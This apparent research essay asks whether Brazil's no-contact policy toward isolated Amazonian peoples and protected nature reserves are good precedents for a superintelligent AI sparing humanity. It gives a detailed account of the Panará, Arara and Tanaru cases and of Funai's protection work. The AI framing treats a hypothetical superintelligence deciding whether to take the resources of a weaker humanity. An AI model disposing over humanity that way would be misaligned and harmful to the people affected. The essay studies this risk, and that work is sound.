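# No-contact policies and nature reserves as precedents for AI restraint toward humanity

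## Isolated peoples, nature reserves and the question about AI

Since 1987, Brazil's policy has been that officials do not seek contact with Indigenous groups living apart from the rest of the country, and that they keep other people away from them. India, Peru, Ecuador and Colombia have similar rules. Governments around the world have also set aside large areas of land and sea as nature reserves. In all these cases, a party with the power to take what a weaker one has, whether timber, ore or grazing land, has undertaken to leave it alone. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence are interested in why the stronger party holds back, and whether its reasons survive once holding back means giving up a lot, because some of them hope that an AI far stronger than humanity would spare it in much the same way.

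### Who the isolated peoples are

An isolated people is an Indigenous group that has no sustained relations with the society around it. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, in *Indigenous Peoples in Voluntary Isolation and Initial Contact in the Americas* (2013), adds that such groups generally reject contact with anyone outside their own people. Its definition includes groups that broke off earlier contact with outsiders. The Commission considers the more common term "uncontacted" strictly speaking wrong, because many of these people or their ancestors have met outsiders, and most of those meetings were violent.

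A recently contacted people is a group whose regular relations with outsiders are new, so it is still highly vulnerable to disease and dependence. The Commission calls this "initial contact" and warns against reading "initial" as a matter of dates, because a group may have met outsiders long ago and still understand little about how the surrounding society works.

Nearly all isolated people know something of the outside world and keep away from it. According to *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), by the campaign group Survival International, some groups raid nearby villages or shout warnings from a distance, while others stay out of sight and leave crossed spears or snares on their hunting paths. Most have metal tools, which they get by trading with other tribes, taking them from settlements or finding them washed up on a shore. Fábio Ribeiro, an anthropologist who coordinates a Brazilian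 observatory of isolated peoples, told Gonçalves (2025), in *Brazil has highest number of isolated tribes, but protection is patchy*, that they keep away mainly because they are survivors of massacres and raids. Some critics therefore object to calling the isolation "voluntary". The Commission keeps the word because it considers a decision made under pressure to be still the group's own, and one that others should respect.

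Survival International counted at least 196 isolated peoples and groups in ten countries. Brazil has 124, Peru 28, Colombia 18, Bolivia 13, Venezuela four, Ecuador three and Paraguay one. Another eight live in India, Indonesia and West Papua, which Indonesia governs but Survival International lists separately. The national figures add up to slightly more than the total because some groups straddle borders. Nobody knows how many people belong to these groups, but the Commission cited a rough estimate of 10,000 for the Americas. The Mashco Piro of Peru, the largest group, may number 750 or more, while some groups have only a few survivors.

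Official counts are lower, and they vary. Gonçalves reports that in December 2025 Funai, Brazil's federal agency for Indigenous peoples, had 115 groups on its register and had confirmed 29. By May 2026 the register stood at 114, again with 29 confirmed (Brasil 247, 2026). *Brazil has 119 indigenous groups in isolation* (Bond, 2025) reports a Catholic missionary council's count of 119. For South America as a whole, Mongabay's *Methods to recognize the Amazon's isolated peoples* (2025) gives 188 records, of which governments recognise only 60.

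Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Brazil registers each group separately even where several probably belong to one people, so its isolated Yanomami appear as eight entries. Peru counts the Mashco Piro as one people, although they live in separate bands across an area nearly half the size of Costa Rica. Survival International kept each country's own method, so its total of 196 combines groups counted in different ways. It also includes groups that no government has confirmed, if at least two well-tested first-hand accounts support them. Survival International attributes the rise from its 2000 estimate of "at least 70" largely to better documentation.

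### Why a friendly visit can kill

Influenza and measles circulate all the time in large populations. Most adults there have been infected or vaccinated, so only some people are susceptible in an outbreak, and the others can nurse them. An isolated group has had little or no such exposure. Vaz (2024), in *Pueblos Indígenas en Aislamiento y Contacto Inicial y la Extracción de Minerales*, a paper for a United Nations expert meeting, calls this a lack of immune memory and gives flu as an example of an infection that can be lethal as a result. One visitor with a cough can start an outbreak that leaves nearly everyone in a village too sick to hunt, harvest or fetch water at the same time, and people who might have recovered then die of hunger or neglect.

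Alex Tinyú, a Nukak man from south-east Colombia, was a child when missionaries, settlers and armed groups entered his people's territory in the late 1980s. He told Survival International that a flu epidemic killed entire families and left children with no parents or grandparents. Some of the children starved, some were killed by jaguars, and some fell into rivers.

The infection also spreads to people the visitor never meets. In 1973 some of the Cinta Larga people of western Brazil, curious about an aeroplane, set up camp across the river from the settler town of Aripuanã. Disease killed 38 of the 69 who made the journey, and the survivors took it home to a village whose people had never seen a settler. A Cinta Larga man named Pio recalled that people would get better, walk to another village and pass the flu on, and that this went on for three years.

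A campaigning organisation collected these memories, in some cases decades afterwards, but officials who made first contact for the Brazilian state say much the same. Sydney Possuelo, who later ran Funai's unit for isolated peoples, says in Survival International's *This man made first contact with 9 uncontacted tribes* that he learned on the job that measles meant "annihilation of their people" for such a group. Epidemics after contact have often killed more than half of a people. A visitor bringing gifts can do as much damage as an armed one, so a state that means to leave an isolated people alone has to keep well-meaning visitors away too.

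### Protected areas

A protected area, also called a nature reserve here, is land or sea that a government or other owner has legally set aside for conservation. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), a membership body of governments and conservation groups, sorts protected areas by what they are managed for, which varies widely.

| IUCN category | Name | What goes on inside |
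|---|---|---|
| Ia | Strict nature reserve | Almost nothing except research and monitoring |
| Ib | Wilderness area | Very little; large areas without significant settlement |
| II | National park | Protection of whole ecosystems, with visitors |
| III | Natural monument or feature | Protection of one thing, such as a cave or an ancient grove |
| IV | Habitat or species management area | Often regular intervention on behalf of particular species |
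| V | Protected landscape or seascape | Farming, villages and other long-standing human use |
| VI | Protected area with sustainable use of natural resources | Low-level extraction, such as small-scale fishing or timber cutting |

Only the top categories in this table closely resemble a no-contact policy. A category V landscape may contain towns, and category VI areas are managed partly for harvesting natural resources.

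The headline figures include all of them. The newest, from August 2026, are on Protected Planet's *Discover the world's protected and conserved areas*, which draws on the official world database. Protected areas cover 17.36% of the world's land and inland waters and 9.81% of the sea. The shares rise to 18.45% and 10.03% when they include places that serve another purpose but still conserve nature, such as certain military ranges or sacred forests. Governments agreed in 2022 to raise both shares to 30% by 2030.

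Statisticians calculate such percentages by laying the reported boundaries over a map and dividing the area inside by the total, as Our World in Data explains for the national figures. The result measures how much area has been promised protection, and it is harder to find out whether those promises are kept. *World reaches milestone for nature* (IUCN, 2026) reports that ocean coverage has passed 10%, but that the last full assessment found reports on management effectiveness for just 1.3% of the ocean. It also warns that destructive activities may continue even in actively managed marine reserves. Coverage is 1.66% on the high seas, which belong to no country and make up more than 60% of the ocean's surface.

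### The argument about AI, and four tests for a precedent

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task. The hopeful argument is that such an AI could draw on so much energy and material, on Earth and in space, that what humanity needs to live would be a tiny part of the total. The AI would then give up very little by leaving people alone, and even a faint preference for doing so might be enough. In the scenario *AI 2040*, 99% of the world has become historic and nature preserves by 2036, while robot industry crowds into special zones and moves into space. One commenter on *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, a critical response to that scenario, guesses that an early superintelligence would need at most 1% of the planet's surface. The response itself is more skeptical, pointing out that preserved places need upkeep and that the scenario gives nobody a clear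 reason to pay for it. This is a fair complaint about the hopeful argument in general, because even when there is little reason to seize something, someone still has to want it spared.

We can look for examples of such wants in human history, but many weak parties have survived beside strong ones for reasons unrelated to restraint. A case is a precedent only if the stronger party knew the weaker party was there, could have taken from it, had something to gain by doing so, and kept refraining over time.

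In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, rubber barons enslaved and killed thousands of Indigenous people in the western Amazon. Survival International thinks many of the isolated groups there today probably descend from people who escaped. Those people survived because the barons failed to catch them, not because the barons spared them. A superintelligence would presumably not have that difficulty, so their survival is no guide to what it would do. The same problem affects the whole sample of isolated peoples. The Inter-American Commission notes that they live in the most remote and inaccessible places in South America, which is what one would expect if outsiders had long ago overrun everyone they could easily reach.

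North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, is about the size of Manhattan, and its inhabitants shoot arrows at people who try to land. India leaves them alone. Apart from some fishing, it is hard to identify anything India loses by this. The Sentinelese are one of only two groups on Survival International's list who are not mainly threatened by people seeking their land. On Great Nicobar, in the same archipelago, the Indian government plans a huge industrial port where the mostly isolated Shompen live. This contrast makes North Sentinel a weak precedent, because the forgone value there (what the stronger party gives up by leaving the weaker one and its land alone) is low.

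Much of the Amazon does better on this test. Gonçalves cites a survey of 55 Brazilian groups, confirmed or under study, which found that areas under review for rare-earth and critical-mineral mining surround 80% of them. Across South America, Vaz found that 51% of the places with records of isolated peoples overlap with legal mining zones. Of the 5,238 zones involved, 3,710 were only applications and 162 were producing. These zones are mostly land that somebody wants but has not yet obtained, although an application may fail for lack of ore as easily as for lack of a permit.

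*Knowledge of the weaker party.* Possuelo recalls that before Brazil's military government began driving roads through the Amazon in the 1970s, people thought the region was empty. A group that lived there undisturbed in 1960 was left alone partly because outsiders didn't know it existed. A state can also benefit from not knowing. Antenor Vaz, who has worked on finding and protecting isolated peoples since 1988, told Mongabay that once a state admits a people exists, it has to mark out a territory for them, often on land that ranchers, oil companies or miners want. By his count, 128 of the 188 recorded groups have no recognition and therefore no rights that anyone will enforce. If their forest is still standing, that is little evidence of how the state would choose between them and those industries.

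*Restraint over time.* Funai had closed Ituna-Itatá, an area in the Brazilian state of Pará, to outsiders because of signs that an isolated group lived there. According to Survival International, officials under President Jair Bolsonaro (2019–2022) conspired to suppress the evidence so as to open the area to cattle ranching. A few years earlier, Ituna-Itatá would have counted as a success. Even the cases where restraint has held are recent. Indian officials were still occasionally trying to contact the Sentinelese in the 1990s, and Brazil's policy is less than forty years old. Humanity would need an AI's restraint to last longer than that.

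The Massaco territory, in the Brazilian state of Rondônia, comes closer than most to passing all four. Funai had reports of an unknown people there, and in 1988 it asked Vaz to help lead a team that would prove they existed without meeting them. No procedure existed for this. Until the policy changed, officials who came across such a group were supposed to make contact. The team worked from the traces people leave in a forest. In 1998 Brazil gave the territory full legal recognition for the sole use of its inhabitants, whom no outsider had yet seen. Ranchers and loggers were clearing forest fast in that part of the Amazon.

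## Why Brazil stopped seeking contact in 1987

### Contact as government policy

Brazil began seeking out isolated groups as a humane reform. In 1910 it founded the Indian Protection Service (SPI) and put Colonel Cândido Rondon in charge. Missionaries had provided nearly all the help that Indigenous people received until Brazil became a republic in 1889, according to Bigio (2007), in *A ação indigenista brasileira sob a influência militar e da Nova República*. The new government separated church and state and wanted a secular programme. Rondon had met many Indigenous groups while running telegraph lines across western Brazil. He did not let his men shoot at them, and his motto was "die if necessary, never kill". Possuelo told Mongabay that when an arrow hit Rondon's bandolier near a Nambikwara village, Rondon held his officers back on the grounds that they were the invaders.

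The Service used gifts instead of force. An expedition, later called an attraction front, camped near a group, left tools and other goods where people would find them, and waited for somebody to come to meet it, which could take years. Government field specialists called sertanistas led this work.

The SPI aimed to integrate Indigenous people into Brazilian society. Its officials regarded being Indigenous as a passing stage before people became ordinary Brazilian workers, and after 1930 they tried to run the Service's posts as farms, with the local official as a kind of foreman. Funai replaced the SPI in 1967, after a corruption scandal, and kept the same aim. Its founding law committed the agency to respecting Indigenous communities and their land, but also to providing an education that would lead to their "progressive integration" into national society.

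Possuelo said in an interview with Angelo (2007), *Q&A With Iconoclast Who Makes First Contact With Amazonian Tribes*, that owners of rubber forests used to call in the SPI to remove people from land the owners considered theirs, and that local interests paid for many of the contact expeditions. José Maria da Gama Malcher, a former director of the SPI, wrote in 1963 that it had drawn tribes towards "civilization" without the means to help them through the first shocks, and so had contributed to their destruction.

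The military government of 1964–1985 used contact mainly for road building. Military officers ran Funai until July 1983, except for a few months in 1979 when its president was a former head of the national highways department. A 1974 Funai list of its attraction fronts places two of them on the new Trans-Amazonian Highway, at camp no. 3 and kilometre 75.

### The Panará and the Arara

In the late 1960s the Panará lived in eight villages around the Peixoto de Azevedo river in central Brazil. The government planned a road through their land from Cuiabá to Santarém. In 1967 the sertanista Cláudio Villas-Bôas found one of the villages from the air, and its people shot arrows at his plane. For more than five years the Panará kept moving camp to avoid the expeditions that followed. *Better alone than in bad company*, an essay by health workers with long experience of such groups, reports that survivors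 remember people developing coughs and fevers as they fled, and dying quickly. The essay suggests that the expeditions' gifts may have carried the infection.

Villas-Bôas's party finally met the Panará on 4 February 1973. By then, road workers had also brought them flu and diarrhoea. Akè Panará, a chief, recalled that people were too weak to bury the dead and that vultures ate the bodies. In January 1975 the air force flew the survivors 250 km to the Xingu Indigenous Park, where other peoples already lived. *Isolated groups*, an article in the online encyclopedia Indigenous Peoples in Brazil, puts their number at 87, down from an earlier 400. Rocha, who studied the court case that the Panará later won against the state, counts more than 170 deaths between contact and the airlift. If both sources are right, perhaps 140 others had died before the official first contact.

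In 1980 researchers tested the survivors' blood for antibodies to influenza. None had antibodies to the strains that had circulated up to 1967, when the expeditions began. Only 5% had antibodies to strains from the years up to 1973, and 55% had antibodies to strains from the years up to 1980. This is consistent with the group never having been exposed to flu before the expeditions. The low figure for 1973 may also mean that many who caught flu in the contact years died of it, since only survivors could be tested.

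The Panará eventually did better than most. When some of them flew over their old land in 1991, they saw that prospectors, settlers and ranchers had destroyed six of the eight villages. They gave up most of the territory and claimed a part that nobody had occupied, and in 1995 and 1996 many of them moved there. A court ordered the government and Funai to pay them 4,000 times the minimum monthly wage. By 2022 there were 704 Panará, according to Indigenous Peoples in Brazil's *Panará*.

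The Arara, in the state of Pará, lived in small groups that gathered in the dry season to hunt, feast and arrange marriages. Engineers routed the Trans-Amazonian Highway along the high ground at the centre of Arara territory. The road cut through gardens and hunting trails and made it hard for the groups on either side to meet. Funai set up an attraction front in 1971, as *Território, conhecimento tradicional e sobrevivência* (2024) recounts, but the Arara avoided or fought it for a decade. In December 1979 they badly wounded several Funai workers with arrows, and the agency sent for Possuelo.

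Possuelo tried to make contact properly. He proposed removing the settlers who had moved in along the highway, and he asked for medical staff and a helicopter because he expected disease. In the summer of 1981, O Estado de São Paulo's *Araras visitam sertanistas* reported that nine Arara, including women and children, had visited the Funai post unarmed. Possuelo told Mongabay that some of the Arara asked to see the town. After they came back, part of the group stayed at the post and part returned to the forest. Those at the post began to cough, and the staff gave them antibiotics at once, but nobody could treat those who had left. Search parties found several of them dead, including a woman whose young daughter was still trying to nurse. Another sertanista, Wellington Figueiredo, remembered reaching a village that year where everyone lay in hammocks, too weak to move, except for one woman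 and a boy of about seven who were feeding the rest.

The Arara figures are less certain than the Panará ones. The only early estimate comes from an adventurer who followed their trails in 1964 and used the trails' width and wear to estimate that there were more than 300 people. Indigenous Peoples in Brazil's *Arara* gives a population of 195 for 1998. About 30% of them were born after permanent contact, so roughly 140 had lived through it. But the Arara also fought the neighbouring Kayapó in the mid-1960s, so disease after contact explains only part of the decline. By 2014 the population had recovered to 377.

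| People | Earlier estimate | Later figure | What the state was building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panará | 400 | 87 (1975) | Cuiabá–Santarém road |
| Arara | more than 300 (1964) | 195 (1998) | Trans-Amazonian Highway |
| Waimiri Atroari | about 3,000 | about 500 (by 1986) | BR-174 highway |
| Cinta Larga | about 5,000 (1960s) | 1,000 at most (1986) | Roads and other projects |

Funai reached one last Arara group, at Cachoeira Seca, in 1987, the year it changed its policy. In 1998 this group had 56 members, all descended from one woman. The state did not formally establish their territory until 2016 (Mongabay, *Arara Indians in Brazilian Amazon finally given right to their land*, 2016). In November 2025 the anthropologist Márnio Teixeira-Pinto gave Funai a 36-page report that warned of imminent genocide there. According to Correio Braziliense (2025), the report describes drugs, alcoholism and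 prostitution, and many of the women no longer want children.

### How many people died

The Panará and the Arara are famous partly because their stories are so bad, so they may not be typical. Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill (2015), in *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia*, searched ethnographies and news reports for accounts of epidemics. A typical entry records that 32 of 180 people died of measles in a certain year. They found 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008, with more than 11,000 deaths. Across these epidemics, the median share of the population that died per year was 18% and the mean was 25%, with a range from less than 1% to 97%. Measles, influenza and malaria accounted for three-quarters of the cases in which the disease was recorded.

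Walker and colleagues then fitted a model in which the death rate depends on the calendar year and the number of years since contact. The model predicts a death rate of 24% for an epidemic at the moment of contact in 1963, the average year in the sample. The rate falls by about 3% of its value with each year since contact, and by about another 1.6% with each calendar year. The predicted rate for an epidemic at the moment of contact in 2015 is 10%. Walker and colleagues take this decline as an argument for planned contact with doctors present.

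The decline is probably real, but there is little evidence for the most recent part of it. Only four of the epidemics came after 2000, and two of those were hepatitis, probably of a type that kills few people. The data also don't show how much of the decline came from better medicine and how much from growing immunity. The averages could be too high or too low. Writers are more likely to record a terrible epidemic than a mild one, which raises the averages, but nobody was there to count people who died in the forest while fleeing from an expedition, which lowers them.

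Some evidence suggests that those uncounted deaths were numerous. *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) uses repeated censuses of Brazil's 238 contacted societies. For 22 of them, estimates from an average of 45 years before contact put the population at 5.5 times its size at contact. In 24 societies with good counts after contact, numbers fell by another 43% on average, reaching their low point about nine years after contact. The estimates from before contact must be rough, but if they are anywhere near right, most of the loss took place before any official arrived. Disease can spread through neighbouring peoples, and armed men can arrive, before officials do, so a rule that restrains only officials would not have prevented those deaths.

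Within a decade of contact, most of these surviving societies were growing, typically by about 4% a year, which is among the highest rates known for any human population. Several had fallen to fewer than ten people before recovering. However, the study covers only peoples that still exist, so it doesn't show how many died out.

The anthropologist Darcy Ribeiro compared the Indigenous groups known in Brazil in 1900 with those that remained in 1957, and found that 87 of 230 had disappeared. The SPI, whose job was to protect these people, existed for most of that period. Ribeiro's number can't be exact, because groups that outsiders believed extinct sometimes turned up again. The Arara did, as did the Panará, who descend from a people that outsiders had thought extinct early in the century. Even so, the disappearances Ribeiro counted are evidence against treating today's isolated peoples as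 proof of human restraint.

Better care would have saved many of the dead. Indigenous people produce antibodies as other people do, and many of the sick died because they lacked food and nursing. One sertanista recalled that a colleague took five newly contacted Xikrin to Altamira and that they came back to the camp with flu. The camp had no medicine, and when the sertanista went to Altamira to ask his chief for some, the chief said there was no money for it. Fifty-five people died. But when measles reached the upper Xingu in 1954, doctors did what they could with the medicine of the time, and 114 of the 654 people who caught it still died.

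### The meeting of June 1987

In 1986 Funai still intended to contact the last isolated groups, and it had announced a special plan to attract them. That October, missionaries, anthropologists, lawyers and the Union of Indigenous Nations met and objected in a joint statement that the plan seemed intended to make way for new government projects. Funai's new internal rules of March 1987 nevertheless set up an office to coordinate the attraction and contact of "aloof" Indians.

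Three months later, from 22 to 27 June, Possuelo brought Funai's sertanistas together for their first national meeting. Many of them had led contact expeditions. In their final document, they said Funai should make contact only when a group could clearly no longer hold out against the farms surrounding and invading its land. They called on Funai to map every isolated group in Brazil immediately, close their territories to outsiders, and guard the boundaries. Some disliked the change. One complained that it would take away the glory of their profession, which was to discover unknown peoples and show them to the world. Possuelo answered that the glory should lie in defending people they would never see.

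Funai turned the conclusions into two orders. Order 1900 replaced the office for aloof Indians with one for isolated Indians, and stated that finding such a group did not necessarily oblige anyone to contact it. Order 1901 created a protection system with separate branches for locating groups, for surveillance and for contact. Funai's *Sistema de Proteção ao Índio Isolado* dates Order 1901 to 6 July 1987.

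In 1987 Funai made contact the exception, but never banned it. Before then, the existence of an isolated group was reason enough to contact it, and afterwards officials needed a special reason. According to a later Funai presentation, the agency may make contact when the state cannot reverse the danger to a group and the group won't survive without intervention. Funai made contact with five groups between 1987 and 2013, according to Pulitzer Center's *Is Brazil Prepared for a 'Decade of Contacts' with Emerging Tribes?* (2015).

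The sertanistas prescribed contact in places where they expected that nobody could stop outsiders from pressing in. This exception was sensible for field workers who knew how weak Funai was, but it also meant that the no-contact rule was most likely to fail where outsiders most wanted the land.

The new constitution of October 1988 gave the policy a firmer legal basis. Article 231 recognises Indigenous peoples' customs, languages and beliefs, and their "original rights" to the lands they traditionally occupy. It requires the federal government to mark out and protect those lands. Besides villages and gardens, these lands include the areas a people needs for its livelihood, for the natural resources it depends on, and for its physical and cultural survival according to its own customs. The article does not specifically mention isolation. It matters to isolated peoples because it does not require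 them to integrate, or to ask for their land in order to have a claim to it. Legal recognition did not mean that boundaries had been marked, however. At the end of 1987 the government recognised 467 Indigenous areas, covering almost a tenth of the country, but had marked out only 37% of that land.

### Why the policy changed

The sertanistas say they changed their minds because they had watched people die. Possuelo names the Arara expedition as the turning point. He had prepared for an epidemic and people died anyway, so he could no longer believe that more equipment would make the next contact go well. However, he told Angelo that the change was gradual, with no single moment of insight, and that it took him a decade to get people to listen. He gave these accounts many years later, and they present him as the hero. But the 1987 document supports him, since it came from men who had built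 their careers on contact and now advised against it.

Experience can't fully explain the change, because the facts had long been known. In 1913 Luiz Horta Barboza, a member of the SPI's staff, reported that influenza had killed more than half of the Kaingang of São Paulo since early 1912. He described helpers reaching one group and finding only bones. Malcher's complaint dates from 1963. The agency had this evidence in its own files, yet it went on making contact for more than seventy years. The usual belief was that settlers would eventually reach every group, and that it was better for officials to get there first. The new view in 1987 was that the state could choose to keep settlers out.

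The change needed a receptive government, and the end of military rule in 1985 helps to explain its timing. *Better alone than in bad company* links the meeting to the return of democracy, which let specialists criticise government projects more freely and independent groups meet, publish and lobby. But the new civilian government was still not generous towards Indigenous peoples. In September 1987, less than three months after the Funai orders, President José Sarney issued a decree giving the military-dominated National Security Council a say in where Indigenous lands near the border would lie. Another decree divided Indigenous land into two classes, and Funai's leadership said that "integrated" groups no longer needed large territories. Protests kept the second decree from taking effect. In 1988 Funai proposed splitting the land of the Yanomami, a large people in the far north, into nineteen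 pieces. The no-contact policy seems to have been the work of one small part of the state, and the rest of the government did not share its approach.

Indigenous organisations clearly mattered for Article 231. Pontes, Machado and Santos, in *Políticas Antes da Política de Saúde Indígena*, credit the Indigenous movement and its allies with winning recognition during the writing of the constitution, and *Cidadanização e etnogêneses no Brasil* (2018) makes a similar case. The organisations' part in the June decision is harder to judge. Critics at the October 1986 meeting attacked Funai's plan for the last isolated groups. Funai staff attended, and eight months later Funai adopted much of what the critics wanted. This sequence suggests that the meeting influenced Funai, but doesn't show that it did.

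The case that foreign pressure caused the change is weaker still. The main international treaty on Indigenous populations, a 1957 International Labour Organization convention that Brazil brought into force in 1966, called for protecting *and integrating* them, so it supported the old aim. Possuelo doesn't mention foreign pressure when he explains the change. The European Union did help later, by paying for work in the Javari valley from the end of the 1990s.

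The remaining explanation, and the least flattering, is that by 1987 the policy cost the government little. The great Amazon highways of the 1970s were already built, and the peoples in their way had died or moved. Most of the groups still isolated lived far from roads and towns, where land was cheap. Possuelo himself told Angelo that finding a group and marking out its land was much cheaper than making contact, because contacted people come to depend on the state for food and medicine.

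The evidence that the government gave up little by leaving isolated groups alone is circumstantial, and some of it points the other way. The critics of 1986 were worried about mining and new infrastructure in the very areas where these groups lived, and the sertanistas wrote about farms that were already closing in, so somebody wanted at least part of this land. Still, giving up little would explain why a government with so little sympathy for Indigenous land claims let the orders stand. I think the deaths explain what the sertanistas asked for, while the political opening and the small sacrifice required of the government explain why they got it. How much the government had to give up when Funai closed later territories varied from one to the next, and it was rising in places such as Rondônia, where ranchers were already clearing the forest.

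## How Brazil's no-contact policy works

The 1987 orders gave Funai the task of finding isolated peoples, closing their land and keeping everyone else out, without meeting them. Over the following decades, the agency developed a procedure that starts with a rumour of an isolated group and, if it succeeds, ends with a demarcated territory and a guard post on the river. The process can stall at any step, and most groups on Funai's register are still in the early stages.

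### From a rumour to the register

Most cases begin when someone reports a possible sign of an isolated group. A hunter might find a footprint where nobody should be, or a pilot might notice a roof in unbroken forest. Neighbouring Indigenous people are often the best informants, because they can tell which broken branches their own people didn't leave. Officials at Funai's headquarters in Brasília enter the report in the register and give the group one of three grades.

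| Grade | What Funai has | Groups, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Reports that it has not yet investigated systematically | about 60 |
| Under study | Strong signs and some fieldwork, but no conclusive proof | about 25 |
| Confirmed | Conclusive evidence from its own field teams | 29 |

The total of 114 groups and the count of 29 confirmed groups are official figures. The other two numbers are estimates, which assume that the mining survey of 55 groups "confirmed or under study" included every group in those two grades. Regardless of how the unconfirmed groups are divided, Funai has confirmed the existence of only about a quarter of the groups it lists.

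A protection front, the Funai field unit for the region, is responsible for moving a group up a grade. Its team searches on foot, sometimes for weeks, for what people have left behind. The size of an abandoned shelter suggests how many people slept there. Where someone has opened a trunk for honey, the cuts can show what kind of tool they used, and the regrowth around the tree shows roughly how long ago. The team has to rule out loggers and hunters from nearby villages, who also leave traces. When the signs are very fresh, it turns back because the people may be close enough to catch a disease from the team.

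Some peoples are much easier to monitor by aircraft and satellite than others. Groups that plant gardens make clearings and build large houses, so analysts can follow a village from above for years and see when it moves. Nomadic hunters such as the Awá, in the north-east of the Amazon, sleep in small shelters that the trees hide from satellites. Flying low for a better look frightens people, as Villas-Bôas found when the Panará shot arrows at his plane.

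Meeting an isolated group would be the surest evidence that it exists, but the policy is meant to prevent such meetings. People whose parents survived massacres are also good at leaving few traces. An expedition that finds nothing is hard to interpret. The group may have moved, died out or never existed, or the team may have searched the wrong place. People who want the land can use this uncertainty to accuse Funai of inventing its inhabitants.

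Funai has good reason to close land on incomplete evidence. If it turns out that no group lives there, some ranchers or loggers lose the use of the land for a few years. But if Funai leaves land open because it couldn't prove that a group was there, the group may die without anyone outside finding out, and the lack of fresh traces will then seem to show that the doubters were right. Officials, however, hear complaints only about land closed by mistake.

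### Closing the land

Funai's president can close an area to outsiders by signing a use restriction under Decree 1775 of 1996, which lets the agency control entry wherever it has established that isolated people are present. Funai doesn't have to settle who owns the land first, so in principle it can act within days. The orders have usually lasted two or three years, after which the agency has to renew them.

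Field staff gather the evidence and headquarters decides whether to act on it, sometimes years later. In 2021 a Funai team found signs of an unknown group near the Purus river, in the south of Amazonas state. The team considered the evidence good enough to justify protection and asked Brasília for it. Funai did not close the area, called Mamoriá Grande, until December 2024, after the government and Funai's leadership had changed.

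Because protection orders expire, Funai has to keep showing that people still live on the protected land. Two men of the Piripkura people, Pakyi and Tamandua, live in a large forest in Mato Grosso that ranchers and loggers want. The authorities have long known both men by name, but the order protecting the forest depends on their presence, so Jair Candor, a Funai official who has followed them since 1989, makes regular expeditions to look for signs that they are still alive. The documentary *Piripkura* (2017) follows one of these searches. Some governments have let such orders lapse.

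Demarcation gives permanent protection, but it takes much longer. Funai appoints a technical group led by an anthropologist, who would normally ask the inhabitants where they hunt, plant and bury their dead. For an isolated people, the group has to infer the boundary from traces collected over several seasons. Funai's president approves the group's report, and anyone can object until 90 days after its publication. The justice minister then declares the boundaries, Funai marks them on the ground, and the president of Brazil ratifies them.

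Opponents can lobby or sue at each of these stages. Funai found camps of the Kawahiva, a nomadic people in Mato Grosso, in 1999, but the justice minister did not declare their territory until 2016, when nobody had yet marked its boundary. During those 17 years, the Kawahiva depended on temporary orders and on whoever was available to enforce them.

### Guarding the way in

Funai has eleven protection fronts, all in the Amazon region. Each runs one or more bases, normally on a river or road that intruders would have to use. The Javari valley, on the Peruvian border, is about the size of Austria and has more isolated groups than any other Indigenous territory in Brazil. One of its main bases stands where the Ituí and Itaquaí rivers meet, so that staff can stop boats bound for either. The staff turn back fishermen, hunters and missionaries, and they patrol for new trails and camps. They usually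 need the police, the army or the environment agency to make arrests. Intruders have killed people doing this work.

A government can't protect isolated people simply by leaving them alone, because loggers, miners and missionaries are private citizens who act on their own account. To keep its promise, the state has to restrain its own population for as long as the forest is worth entering. The isolated people can't report intruders, and they don't know where the legal boundary runs. They may follow game across it in the dry season, so guards have to learn their movements and adjust.

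Preventing disease adds to the work. A front's staff have to be healthy before they go in, and health workers need to vaccinate nearby villages, because a neighbour with measles is a danger even if no stranger passes the guard post. Vaccinations and patrols are easy to cut because stopping either for a year may cause no harm.

Funai has few people to do this work. In the early 2020s it had well under 2,000 permanent employees for all its responsibilities, while Indigenous lands covered more than a tenth of Brazil. That is at least 500 square kilometres per employee, counting office staff. The agency fills gaps with temporary workers, and in 2026 it advertised more than 800 temporary posts, according to Diário do Nordeste's *Indígenas isolados se aproximam de aldeia no Maranhão; Funai se mobiliza* (2026). Temporary staff are poorly suited to this job because a tracker needs years to learn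 one group's habits and takes that knowledge along when the contract ends.

The money is also modest. Funai's entire budget in the early 2020s was around 650 million reais a year, or some 130 million US dollars, for its work with all of Brazil's 1.7 million Indigenous people. In 2023 the federal government spent about 2.1 trillion reais, leaving out interest and other payments on its debt. Funai's share works out at

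650 million ÷ 2.1 trillion ≈ 0.03%,

or three reais in every 10,000. The protection fronts receive only part of this. The health service and the police pay their own staff, but even if their work for isolated peoples cost as much again as the whole of Funai, the total would stay below 0.1%. These sums leave out the forgone value of the land, which is probably the larger cost.

Brazil can therefore easily afford the direct cost of leaving isolated peoples alone, but it has often failed to pay it. Funai shut several of its bases after budget cuts in 2017. Low cost alone, the basis of the hopeful argument about AI, did not secure the funding here, because someone with influence has to insist on it every year, and isolated peoples have no votes and make no demands.

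### One man on the Tanaru land

The most extreme case of this work concerned a single person. In June 1996, a Funai team in the state of Rondônia found a camp and other traces of an isolated people. Based on local accounts, the team believed that six of them had been alive the year before, and that an attack by ranchers in late 1995 had left one survivor. Nobody ever learned his name or language. Brazilians called him the "Man of the Hole" after the deep pits he dug. Some were traps for animals, while the ones inside his huts may have had a spiritual meaning.

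Funai at first tried to contact him because it thought a lone man among hostile ranchers was unlikely to be safe. He refused every approach. In 2005 he wounded a member of a Funai team with an arrow, and the agency took this as a refusal and stopped trying.

By then Funai had closed the forest around him, an area of 8,070 hectares known as the Tanaru land and surrounded by cattle ranches. Staff of the Guaporé protection front checked on him from a distance. They left axes, machetes and seeds where he would pass, and he grew maize, bananas and papaya. In 2018 Funai said that over the previous ten years its teams had made 57 trips to monitor him and about 40 more to guard the land, or nearly ten trips a year.

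On 23 August 2022, Altair Algayer, the official who had watched over him for much of that time, found him dead in his hammock with macaw feathers laid around his body. He was perhaps 60 years old. There were no signs of violence or other people, and he seems to have died of natural causes. Funai had recorded 53 huts that he had built, each with a hole inside.

The Tanaru case fits the tests for a precedent well. The state knew he was there and could have moved him at any time, and ranchers wanted the land. Officials still protected it for about a quarter of a century, under very different governments, even though he could give them nothing in return and had shot one of their colleagues. If restraint depended only on what the weaker party can offer, they would have given up early.

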